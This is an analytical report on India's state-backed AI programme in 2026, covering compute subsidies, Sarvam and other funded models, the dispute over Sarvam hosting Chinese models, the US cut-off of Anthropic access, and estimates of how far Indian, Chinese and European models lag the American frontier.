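In July 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told Parliament that the mission had selected 20 proposals for models (12 large and 8 small), supported 237 projects and sanctioned 93.18 lakh (9.3 million) GPU-hours, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The 20 are proposals, not finished models, and some of the 237 projects are very small.

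The GPU-hour total conflicts with what the mission reportedly gave Sarvam alone. Indian Startup News' *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs* reported in 2025 that the company would get 4,096 H100s for six months. If they ran continuously, they would provide 18 million GPU-hours, almost twice the total for all 237 projects.

The cost of the Sarvam grant suggests that the larger number is right. According to TICE News' *IndiaAI Mission Powers Sarvam’s Open Source Leap in AI*, Sarvam's subsidy was ₹98.68 crore, and press reports put the full bill at ₹246.71 crore. Divided by 18 million hours, the bill comes to ₹137 an hour, very close to the agreed hourly rate for an H100.

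The mission's own spending commitments also make 9.3 million hours look too low. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* cites an analysis by the news site ThePrint, which found ₹1,275 crore in committed subsidies across 304 approvals on the mission's computing portal up to 8 October 2026. Over 9.3 million hours, that would be about ₹1,370 an hour, ten times the full hourly price of an H100. Even without the companies and institutes that train models, the approvals came to about ₹217 crore, whereas 9.3 million H100-hours would cost only ₹128 crore at full price.

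The official total may cover only part of the programme, or somebody may have misplaced a decimal point. Ten times as many hours at ₹137 each would cost ₹1,277 crore, almost exactly the committed amount. This match could be a coincidence, because the two totals date from different months and the comparison assumes that the state pays the whole bill. A second minister repeated the 93.18 lakh figure on 6 August, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Until the ministry explains the figure, it is not a reliable basis for estimating how much training India has paid for.

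Subsidies that have been committed may also not have been paid. Takshashila Institution wrote in February 2026 that the mission had disbursed more than ₹1,100 crore in computing subsidies, but by then the mission had received only ₹401 crore for all its work.

### Selection and the state's share

The IT ministry invited proposals for Indian models in January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released R1, according to *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*. It received 67. A committee chose Sarvam first in April, then added the start-ups Soket, Gnani and Gan in May. By February 2026, the programme had 12 teams.

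Official and press accounts differ on how much of a model builder's computing bill the state pays. Sarvam's reported subsidy is exactly 40% of its bill. *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*, in Outlook Business, cites an unnamed source who said that model builders get all their computing free and that the 40% rate applies to other users. In February 2026 PIB put the support at "up to 25%", through a mix of grants and equity. The terms may have changed over time or differed between developers.

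Developers keep the intellectual property in their models, and in return the state may receive shares. According to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*, which relays a June 2026 Economic Times report, Sarvam gave the government compulsorily convertible debentures. These are loans repaid in shares instead of cash. Sarvam's were to convert during the $300 million funding round then under way, and the government expected a stake of 1–2%.

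At Sarvam's valuation of $1.5 billion, such a stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. The reported subsidy was worth about $11 million, so the debentures probably convert at a discount or cover further support. Either way, the state would make a paper profit. It would have little influence over Sarvam as a shareholder and would depend on grant conditions and future orders instead.

Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan object to how the mission divides its money. By ThePrint's count, 16 approvals for model builders took 83% of the committed subsidies, while researchers, students and fellows together received 0.8%. One researcher's subsidy was ₹18. A large training run will always cost far more than a doctoral project, so the percentages alone do not prove unfairness. Their stronger points are that a committee allocating scarce chips will tend to favour established applicants, and that an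 AI industry also needs security firms, chip designers and data suppliers.

### Sarvam's 30B and 105B models

Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar founded Sarvam in 2023. The planned size of its national model changed during the work, from 70 billion parameters in early reports to 120 billion in the government's announcement. In May 2025 Sarvam released Sarvam-M, a 24-billion-parameter model adapted from one of Mistral's. Some Indian commentators were disappointed that the chosen national developer had started from a French model.

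At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Sarvam presented two models it had trained from scratch, one with 30 billion parameters and one with 105 billion. It then published the weights of both under a licence that allows commercial use. Both are mixture-of-experts models. Sarvam says the larger one uses about 10 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, while the smaller one uses about 2.4 billion and was trained on 16 trillion. The larger model compresses its KV cache with a method that DeepSeek developed. The training data combined code, mathematics and general web text with a large share of material in the ten most widely spoken Indian languages.

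On these figures, pretraining took about 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP for the larger model and 2.3 × 10^23 for the smaller. Together they used less than a third of the compute DeepSeek used for V3 more than a year earlier. Even if the chips achieved only 15% of their peak speed, the two runs would have needed about 1.8 million GPU-hours in total, a tenth of the reported grant. The rest may have gone on experiments, failed runs, later training stages and speech models, or Sarvam may not have used all of it.

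Sarvam certainly lost some time to technical problems. NVIDIA, which supplied the chips and later invested in Sarvam, writes that Sarvam's early clusters were unreliable during month-long pretraining runs. Expensive GPUs also sat partly idle while CPUs cleaned the text. A country with little experience of large training runs should expect such problems, and the experience should help the next run go better.

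Sarvam compared its 105-billion-parameter model with open-weight models of similar size, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air. In Sarvam's own tests, the model was about level with them in mathematics and general knowledge but worse at fixing bugs in real software. It also won most comparisons in Indian languages, as judged by another AI model. This is a respectable result for a first attempt at that size, but the rival models dated from the summer of 2025. Sarvam had caught up with good mid-sized models about half a year after their release. By February 2026 the best open-weight models were well ahead, and some were much larger, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, with a trillion parameters.

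Sarvam now plans a model of more than a trillion parameters, which the mission is also supporting. Raghavan wants to use the model for programming, cybersecurity and work on biological molecules, which he says small models cannot do. This is a different aim from serving Indian languages, and it would bring Sarvam much stronger competition.

### BharatGen and Chariot-1

BharatGen, a group of public universities led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, is probably the mission's largest beneficiary. The government announced ₹988.6 crore for it in 2025, ten times Sarvam's subsidy. Its public work so far is modest for that sum. At the February summit it presented Param2, a multilingual model with 17 billion parameters. PIB says BharatGen aims to build models ranging "from billions to trillions of parameters" for researchers, start-ups and public services.

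A university group can publish its data and train students without finding customers. But like the public institutes in Europe, it has no income to pay for a successor model if government funding ends.

The mission launched the Chariot-1 models on 26 November 2026. Their developer, Chariot Artificial Intelligence, is one of the first four teams. It is presumably Gan under a new name, since the other three have kept theirs. The suite consists of a language model and a system that reads text aloud in English and ten Indian languages. According to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026), the team trained three sizes of model together in one run, which was 62% faster than training each separately. The smallest is meant for phones and other small devices.

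Two other teams released models earlier that month. Soket's EKA-1 covers all 22 languages listed in India's constitution and is aimed partly at banks, while ZenteiQ's Dhīr models, with 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, can run on a phone without an internet connection, as IANS reports in *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026). None of these models competes with frontier models, but a clinic or army post with a poor connection may find a small model that runs offline more useful than a leading one it cannot reach.

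### What Indian languages require

India's 2011 census recorded 121 languages (Madgula, 2026, *The Indian Indigenous AI Model Map*). These languages cause three technical problems for models designed mainly for English.

Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and most other major Indian languages use scripts that share a common ancestor and have many corresponding letters for the same sounds. But computers store the letter for "ka" as a different character in each script, so a model has to learn that these characters are related. Tokenizers designed mainly for English also increase the computation needed to process Indian text, as they do for Latvian and Maltese.

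Chariot's method, IndicShift, replaces 1,012 characters from 12 scripts with 350 shared letters, so that what the model learns from a Hindi word can help with a related Bengali one. Its developers report that it produces up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than OpenAI's GPT tokenizer. They also found that, with the same amount of computing, performance was 5–8% better in Indian languages and no worse in English or code.

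Another difficulty is that many Indians switch between Hindi and English within a sentence, and often type Hindi in Roman letters with no fixed spelling. Training on clean books and news articles does not teach a model to handle this, so developers have to collect and sort messy text from the web.

Speech is the hardest of the three. Hundreds of millions of Indians still have basic phones, and many would rather talk than type. A voice service has to understand regional accents over a noisy line and reply quickly enough for a conversation. Sarvam found both kinds of data difficult to handle, according to NVIDIA.

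Foreign models have become much better at Indian languages, at least in text. In the examples OpenAI gave when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024, the new tokenizer used 2.9 times fewer tokens for Hindi and 4.4 times fewer for Gujarati than the old one. That removed much of the extra cost of using these languages. The 2.5-fold saving reported for Chariot-1 depends on which OpenAI tokenizer the team compared it with. Raghavan conceded in November 2026 that models "have become better in Indian languages", but argued that a product for India must be native to them (Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026)).

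Many Indians already use foreign chatbots. *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) cites estimates of 330 million monthly users for ChatGPT in May 2026, 229 million for Gemini and 72 million for Claude. These numbers somewhat overstate how satisfied users are, because American companies have given many Indians free subscriptions. They also provide little information about people who do not use a smartphone or read comfortably. An Indian developer no longer has an obvious advantage in written Hindi, but it has a better chance with phone calls, smaller languages and services that must keep data in India.

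That makes data more valuable than the mission's budget implies. In *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) argues that computing gets cheaper without public help, whereas no foreign company will make India's languages into good training data. AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, shows how useful such work can be. Its translation models cover all 22 constitutional languages, and other Indian labs train on its datasets. Sahdev's argument is convincing for modest-sized language models but less so for frontier models, because the amount of computing needed for a leading training run rises faster than the price of computing falls.

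### Sarvam's customers and revenue

Much of Sarvam's business is in the areas where foreign firms are weakest. It supplies voice services in ten languages for Aadhaar, the national identity system, and an agent for the insurer SBI Life, which has 80 million customers. In July 2026 Sarvam reported handling more than 2 million conversations a day and transcribing over 500,000 hours of audio a month.

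Sarvam's revenue was still small, though it rose from ₹1.5 crore to ₹45.1 crore (about $5 million) in the year to March 2026. That would cover less than a third of the ₹148 crore left on its reported computing bill after the subsidy. Indian users spent ₹113 crore on the ChatGPT app in the second quarter of 2026, two and a half times Sarvam's revenue for the year to March.

Sarvam raised $309 million in a round led by the Indian IT company HCLTech, with $75 million from Nvidia. Dhruvaraj reports that Sarvam has access to about 2,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and wants 10,000. HCLTech is also Sarvam's partner in a planned $1.5 billion data centre in the state of Odisha.

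### The dispute over Chinese models

In mid-November 2026 Sarvam opened Token Factory, which lets developers use models hosted on servers in India and pay by the token. *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that six of the eight models on offer were Chinese, from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. The other two were Google's Gemma and Sarvam's own 105B.

Sarvam runs the service with software that lets one group of chips process the prompt while another generates the reply. The software also caches parts of earlier prompts to avoid processing them again (Business Standard's *Explained* (2026)). This is skilled engineering, but Sarvam could do all of it with a model that someone else had trained.

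On 17 November, as the company publicised the service, Raghavan told a Bengaluru conference that India was in danger of becoming a "digital colony". He compared India's use of foreign AI with the colonial trade in which it exported cotton and imported cloth. Critics asked why a company that gave this warning and had received public money was selling Chinese models.

Their most direct charge is that taxpayers were paying for chips that ran foreign models. The founders deny this and told Bloomberg that private investors had paid for all of Token Factory's chips, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026). On 25 November the IT ministry's top official, S. Krishnan, said the government did "not see any misuse of the support" and would keep backing Sarvam's trillion-parameter model. But he based this partly on "what Sarvam has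 told us", and did not mention an audit. Webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026) also quotes him arguing that AI companies need a way to earn money.

Separate chips do not fully answer the critics, because a training subsidy leaves a company with more private money to spend elsewhere, including on servers for DeepSeek's models. The public would have a stronger complaint if Sarvam stopped developing its own models, which it has not done so far. The government could reduce the doubt by publishing the grant's conditions and the hours Sarvam actually used.

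The commercial case for the service is strong. Sarvam reported that customers were already sending more than 450 billion tokens a day through DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. Kumar puts India's total consumption at a few trillion tokens a day, so Sarvam may be handling a tenth or more of that on a single Chinese model. Few of those customers would pay for a weaker model out of patriotism. If Sarvam didn't offer the best open-weight models, customers would buy access to them elsewhere, and Sarvam would lose revenue that could fund its next training run.

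Token Factory gives India one kind of AI sovereignty, the ability to run a model and keep using it, but not the ability to build one. Customers' prompts stay in the country, and DeepSeek never sees them. Krishnan said government departments use open-weight models for the same reason.

Local hosting also does not make data safe by itself, because a bank that moves from an American supplier to Sarvam still has to trust the company that runs the servers. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan report that criminals sell prompts and answers taken from AI hosting companies for about $1,000 per terabyte, and that some of it contains passwords and details of banks' internal networks. They write that India has no mature security standard for these companies.

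The government may soon give Indian developers a protected market. In *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models*, Business Standard (2026) reported on 9 November that the government might ask defence, aerospace and other critical sectors to put Indian models first and avoid foreign frontier systems. Such a policy would reward Sarvam for its own models, whereas Token Factory mostly rewards it for running other people's. It would also oblige the armed forces to accept any lag in those models' capabilities. India has also sought to protect its access to US AI. In June it asked Washington for assurances against sudden cut-offs, according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026).

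## India's choice between building models and securing access

The American order reached Anthropic shortly before 3 a.m. Indian time on 13 June 2026. India was the company's second-largest market, according to *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026). The immediate damage was limited because Indian customers could still use Anthropic's older models, OpenAI's models and any open-weight model they had downloaded. But the government now had to decide how much to spend on protection against a longer or wider cut-off, and whether to spend it on an Indian frontier model or on more reliable access to foreign models.

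### Proposals in the first days

Tejasvi Surya, a member of parliament for the ruling BJP, said the same day that there was "simply no alternative to building sovereign AI capability", as Prokerala's *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI* (2026) reports. He did not suggest a budget. Mohandas Pai, a venture investor and former chief financial officer of the IT company Infosys, called for a government-backed fund of ₹50,000 crore (about $5 billion) a year. He also wanted a ₹200,000 crore guarantee fund for cloud computing, hardware and chips.

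Pai's proposed fund would spend nearly five times the IndiaAI Mission's whole five-year budget every year. Inshorts' *India way behind on AI, needs ₹50,000 cr/yr fund* quotes Pai as saying that the fund was for "deep tech and AI", so AI labs would get only part of it.

The government's first step was more cautious. Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* relays a mid-June Economic Times report that officials were working on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure. They asked NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, to identify gaps in the existing strategy. Its advice would lead to either a larger IndiaAI Mission or a new programme.

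Officials also wanted more data centres in India so that data would be processed there. This would keep data closer to Indian regulators, but Fable 5 would have stopped working in June even if it had been running on a server in Mumbai.

A second foreign supplier would offer some protection. Kapoor (2026) reports in *National Security vs AI Access* that President Macron spoke that weekend of closer AI cooperation between France and India. Mistral's open-weight models would be an obvious part of that cooperation, though they are weaker than the American models India had just lost access to.

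### The assurance at the Pax Silica summit

In late June S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top official, led India's delegation to the second Pax Silica summit in Washington. India had joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that want AI supply chains independent of China, in February. On the sidelines, the delegation asked how the United States intended to use its controls in future. Krishnan argued that India could not build public services on a technology subject to "abrupt cutoffs".

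Krishnan described the reply on 25 June in two slightly different ways. *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* (Seth, 2026) quotes him as saying that American officials had mentioned that access, "once it is provided, will not be cut off", and adding, "I think that was an assurance." *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* quotes him as saying that the United States would ensure that "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue".

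The first version covers only technology that India already has, so it would not entitle India to a new model. Krishnan also said the Americans were considering a review of models before release. The second version sounds broader, but it depends on India being a trusted partner, and Krishnan did not say that Washington had formally given it that status.

Neither report quotes an American official or mentions a signed document, and nothing on the public record binds the US government. The next day, it exempted its first trusted partners, all of them American companies and federal agencies. Indian users regained access to Fable 5 only when everyone else did.

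In 2018 the US Commerce Department gave India something firmer than an oral assurance by adding it to the countries that can receive many sensitive goods without an individual licence. A similar published exception for AI models would give Indian customers a legal text to rely on, though the department might still override it with a letter to a particular developer. An oral assurance gives less protection, but breaking it would strain diplomatic relations, and American companies can cite it when they lobby against another order.

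### Earlier cut-offs

Indian supporters of self-reliance have older reasons to distrust such assurances. In the late 1980s the United States refused to sell India a Cray supercomputer, and by 1991 a new Indian state research centre had built a supercomputer called PARAM. According to a widely repeated account, the United States also withheld precise satellite positioning data during India's Kargil conflict with Pakistan in 1999. India later built its own navigation system, NavIC.

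The closest precedent came in July 2025, when Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. It did so because the EU had sanctioned Nayara under a law that India had no part in making. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court.

The Nayara case is a stronger argument for having a backup supplier than for building everything at home. PARAM and NavIC show that India can respond to a refusal by building its own technology, but a frontier model needs a successor within months, while a supercomputer or satellite can stay useful for years.

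### The case for a frontier model

Cybersecurity is the best argument for building at the frontier. If attackers have a model as good as Mythos 5 at finding software flaws and Indian agencies do not, the agencies may find those flaws too late. An older open-weight model that answers tax questions well would still be a poor substitute.

Hemant Mohapatra, a partner at the venture capital firm Lightspeed, argues that India's needs are too distinctive for it to copy foreign solutions. In late August 2026, Sarvam was planning to release a trillion-parameter model within six months, and Mohapatra predicted that it would be "very globally competitive" (translated from the Chinese), according to 凤凰网's *印度芯片补贴升级2.0，AI野心遭遇百种方言考验* (2026). Lightspeed was an early investor in Sarvam, so Mohapatra has a financial interest in the company's success.

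In the "digital colony" speech of 17 November, reported by Business Standard, Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan argued on economic grounds that Indians' questions go abroad and help improve foreign models, which then attract more Indian users. "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," he said. This can happen with consumer chatbots, whose developers often train on conversations unless users opt out. The argument applies less to business customers, because the main American developers say they do not train on those customers' data by default.

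Raghavan has a clear interest in persuading the government. Sarvam receives subsidised computing, was publicising Token Factory on the day of the speech, and would gain customers from rules that favoured Indian suppliers. Token Factory runs on Indian servers even when the model is foreign, so his concern about data is as much a reason to host models in India as to train them there.

Cost is the main objection to a frontier model. Sarvam's grant implies a price of roughly ₹137 per GPU-hour, at which ₹50,000 crore would rent about 3.6 billion H100-hours. If final training runs used the shares of compute that Denain and Wu found, the largest could reach between 5 × 10^26 and 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. Pai's fund could pay for a run at least as large as Grok 4's each year, but only if a single lab received all the money and spent it only on computing. The leading developers may already have done runs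 larger than the top of that range.

### The case for smaller models and applications

The government's Economic Survey of early 2026 reportedly favours smaller models built for particular uses. These can run on hardware India already has and are cheap to query and update. The armed forces are already developing language models for air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks, and the government has asked them to consider how they could use models from the IndiaAI Mission, according to Business Standard.

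An official told the newspaper that some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models. The official did not name a test, and the gap on the hardest tasks can be much larger than an average score suggests. Small models also do little to close the gap in cyberdefence. Developers often train small models on the output of stronger ones, so India would still need access to the stronger models.

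Nandan Nilekani, who co-founded Infosys and led the creation of the Aadhaar identity system, has long opposed India racing to build frontier models. In 2024 he argued that India should leave the multibillion-dollar spending to Silicon Valley and use the resulting models. He also wanted India to build small models, using large foreign ones to generate training data.

His position is strongest if competition keeps making good models cheaper and easier to replace. Local knowledge and a way to reach people would then be the scarce parts of a farming or health service, and India is better placed to supply them than a lab in San Francisco. Infosys would also benefit from this strategy, since much of its business is adapting technology for clients.

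The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, still shared much of this view five months after the order. On 6 November he said the government was "very focused on making India the application capital of the world", according to Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*. Takshashila Institution counted 11 mentions of AI in the February budget speech, all about using it in fields such as farming, education and public administration.

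The June order exposed the main weakness of an applications strategy, which is that a foreign government can interrupt its supply of models. *The fable lesson* (Yadav, 2026) argues that India can protect itself through the size of its market, because no large AI company can ignore Indian demand. It cites a report that 41% of Indian workers use AI almost every day, compared with 26% in China and 19% in the United States.

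However, India was already Anthropic's second-largest market on 12 June, and this did not prevent the order. Anthropic wanted to keep serving Indians, but the Commerce Department made the decision. India's market gives it bargaining power over American companies, which can lobby Washington, but this is much weaker than direct bargaining power over Washington.

A cheaper safeguard is to design important services so they can switch models. A hospital system might normally use an American model but keep an open-weight one ready on an Indian server and test it regularly. If access to the American model were cut off, the service would get worse but keep running. This would work for most public services, though not for the few tasks that require the best model available.

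### American investment and cheap access

Private money for an Indian frontier model is scarce. Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026) puts American AI investment at about fifty times India's. Meanwhile, American companies are investing heavily in India. In late 2025 Google promised $15 billion over five years for an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, Microsoft promised $17.5 billion over four years, and Amazon promised $35 billion by 2030 across all its Indian businesses. The February 2026 budget added a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud companies that serve customers worldwide from Indian data centres.

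This investment gives the government some of what it might want from a national lab, including construction work, skilled jobs and servers under Indian jurisdiction. It also makes it more expensive for American companies if the US cuts off India's access. But the companies still own the machines and control the models on them, so the data centres do not make India independent.

Low prices make it even harder for an Indian lab to pay for itself. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's monthly subscription in India costs less than $5, and some users pay nothing. An Indian developer has to match these prices without OpenAI's revenue from richer countries. In the second quarter of 2026, Indians spent money on the ChatGPT app at a rate of about $47 million a year. Even if an Indian lab captured all of that, a year's revenue would cover only about 1% of the research computing for a model trained with 10^27 FLOP,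 using the lowest estimate of $4 billion. The app figure excludes web subscriptions and business customers, but revenue from those would have to be many times larger than app spending to close the gap.

Cheap foreign models also reduce the demand for training chips. At the mission's last count, many of the chips that companies had committed to it were idle or not yet installed. In October, Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported that the companies supplying the chips would probably look for customers abroad. If they do, the chips may train or run foreign models because too few Indian labs can use them.

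### What the government has funded since June

The largest new commitment is for making chips. On 15 July the cabinet approved ₹1.27 lakh crore for Semicon 2.0, the second phase of India's semiconductor programme (Business Today, *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore*, 2026). *India pledges $20 billion to boost chips and smartphones* (Stan, 2026) converts this to $13.3 billion and reports another $6.5 billion for smartphones. The chip programme's budget is about twelve times that of the IndiaAI Mission.

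Semicon 2.0 pays up to half of the early costs of chip design companies and 30% of equipment makers' capital spending. Vaishnaw hopes for self-sufficiency in chips in about six years. In November he said the government was finalising a roadmap for an Indian GPU. If that project succeeds, it will reduce India's dependence on foreign chips, but it cannot help Sarvam train its next model.

In July Vaishnaw also promised more computing capacity for AI, as Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026) reports. Support for models has changed less than some headlines suggest. Outlook Business wrote in June that the government had chosen 12 companies earlier in the year, although Business Today's *India accelerates AI development by backing 12 AI projects* presented a list of projects as a reaction to the Fable 5 ban. The listed amounts total ₹2,194 crore (about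 $230 million), almost half of it for BharatGen. Sarvam's ₹246.72 crore matches its reported computing bill before the subsidy, so the amounts may be project costs rather than government payments.

A second phase of the mission was also under discussion before the order:

| Date | Development |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Press reports of a plan to raise the mission's budget to about ₹20,000 crore |
| September 2025 | An official denies that the ministry is considering this |
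| Before the February 2026 summit | Vaishnaw promises a second phase with more money |
| June 2026 | NITI Aayog begins its review after the American order |
| Late September 2026 | A press report of a separate ₹20,000 crore fund for frontier AI and computing |
| 9 November 2026 | The mission's stated budget is still ₹10,372 crore |

*How India's ₹20,000 Crore AI Mission Could Be a Game Changer* (Outlook Business) reported the original plan. *Push for more AI funds* (Das and Aryan, 2025) reported that industry wanted the increase and quoted the ministry's denial. The Deccan Herald reported Vaishnaw's later promise.

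The fund reported in September would be a more important change. The Hindi newspaper Jagran calls it the central government's National Frontier AI and Compute Fund. Its article is about KBS Sidhu, a retired senior official who wants Punjab to get a fair share of the fund to spend on farming, water management and Punjabi-language models. It is unclear whether the cabinet has approved the fund or how many years the money would have to last.

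At ₹137 per GPU-hour, ₹20,000 crore would rent about 1.5 billion GPU-hours. If one lab received all of them and used the same share for final training runs as before, its largest run would be between 2 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP, at most about the size of Grok 4's training run. Dividing the money among states and sectors, as Sidhu's request implies, would produce many useful smaller models but no frontier model.

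The government may also give Indian labs customers. Under the purchasing policy that officials described in November, it could tell critical state and central departments to avoid foreign frontier models entirely. An American cut-off would then not disrupt those departments, but they would have to do without American models from the start. Avoiding foreign models would make most sense for systems that have to keep working in a war, and least for cyberdefence if no Indian model can yet do the job. Five of the mission's other developers, including Gnani and Tech Mahindra, are due to release models over the next 12 to 15 months, so departments may have few Indian models to choose from in 2027.

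India's next annual budget, due on 1 February 2027, will be the first full one since the order. The spending approved so far suggests a strategy focused on applications, with heavy investment in chips and modest support for Indian models.

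## How fast the programmes can move

Most of these programmes have more computing power than they had a year ago, but so do the American labs they are trying to catch up with. The table compares the programmes as of early December 2026. It includes Moonshot, a private Beijing lab, because its Kimi K3 was China's strongest model when it came out in July.

| Programme | Computing available | Money per year | First model | Recent result |
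|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Undisclosed, short of chips | $23 billion raised in 2026 | November 2023 | V4.1-Flash, September 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Undisclosed, mostly rented | About $620 million spent on research | March 2021 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 |
| Moonshot | Undisclosed, short of chips | About $300 million in sales | 2023 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
| Mistral | 13,800 GB300 chips | €3.7 billion raised or borrowed in 2026 | September 2023 | Medium 3.5, listed in September 2026 |
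| EUROPA | About 8.5 million GPU-hours, plus Domyn's own machine | Computing worth $13–26 million | Due in 2027 | Domyn Edge, a small model, October 2026 |
| EFAI | 100 million GPU-hours a year, by one weak report | $185 million from private backers | No date | Work due to start in spring 2027 |
| IndiaAI Mission | 9.3 million GPU-hours by the official count | About $105 million budgeted for 2026–27 | February 2026 | Chariot-1, November 2026 |

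The money column mixes funds raised, spending, sales and budgets because few of these developers publish comparable accounts. Moonshot's figure is an annualised rate for June from a Bloomberg report relayed by NDTV. Every figure except DeepSeek's is well below what Anthropic now spends on computing in a quarter.

Experienced private teams produce a first model quickly. DeepSeek needed about four months from its founding and Mistral about five, though both began with small models. India's mission took 23 months from cabinet approval to Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model, and 13 of those months passed before it chose Sarvam. OpenEuroLLM took about as long to release a much smaller model. Public programmes lose much of their time selecting developers and arranging computing before training starts.

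### What the GPU-hours would buy

On H100-class chips running at 40% of their peak speed, India's 9.3 million GPU-hours would yield about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and EFAI's 100 million would yield about 1.4 × 10^26. Both figures assume all the hours go to one training run, which will not happen. India's hours are split among 237 projects. If one Indian lab had them all and put 9.6–22.6% into its largest run, the range Denain and Wu found, that run would get 1.3 to 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024. The official Indian total may be ten times too low, in which case India's figures would be ten times higher.

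Training compute also predicts a model's quality less well than one might expect. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about an eighth of what xAI used for Grok 4, yet GPT-5 scores higher on Epoch AI's overall measure of capability. Measuring how far behind a country is therefore requires testing its models.

### How far behind the models are

Epoch AI uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The blogger scaling01 (2026) explains the method, which comes from the statistics of school exams, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Each model has a capability score, and each test has a difficulty and a slope, which describes how sharply results improve as models get more capable. A computer finds the scores, difficulties and slopes that best predict the observed results. A model can therefore receive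 a score without taking every test, and a good result on a hard test counts for more than one on an easy test.

GPT-5 scores 150 on this scale, and the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. The lag is the number of months between an American model first reaching a score and the follower matching it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind.

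CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, runs its own tests and combines the results using similar statistical methods. On its scale, a model with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half the tasks of a certain difficulty, a model 400 points stronger should solve about 91% of them.

| Model | Measure | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---:|
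| Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI's index | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's tests | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI's tests | about 6 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch AI's index, preliminary | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Mistral Medium 3, May 2025 | Implied by Epoch AI's scores | 8–10 months |
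| Sarvam 105B, February 2026 | Implied by a comparable model's score | 13–14 months |

Observers disagreed about how far Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had closed the gap with American models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that an eight-month American lead might have collapsed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated the lag at four months or more, with a median guess of six.

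Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. According to scaling01, 58% of the weight in the Artificial Analysis index goes to agent tasks and short programming tasks, at which Kimi K3 does well. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. A company that wants help with everyday programming can reasonably treat Kimi K3 as nearly equal to the American models, but the broader index is a better guide for a government judging how close China is to the frontier.

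Estimates for Europe and India are rougher. Mistral Medium 3 scored 134.9 in May 2025, but OpenAI's o1-mini had passed that level eight months earlier. Mistral's model trailed the best American model then available by 12 points, or about ten months' progress at the usual rate. Epoch AI gives a wide margin of error for Mistral's score, and Mistral has released better models since. The public European models are further behind. Even Apertus only matched a year-old Llama model that had never led the field.

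The best comparison for Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which it roughly matched in Sarvam's own tests. Epoch AI gives the OpenAI model a score of 140.8, which the American frontier passed in December 2024. If those tests are a fair guide, Sarvam was about 14 months behind the American frontier in February 2026, and further behind at fixing bugs.

### Why tests can understate the lag

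Many well-known tests have become too easy to separate the best models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 answered 98.6% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 99.5% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the version of Mythos announced in April. On graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%. The gap was much larger on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model must rewrite a working program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on it and Mythos Preview 80.1%.

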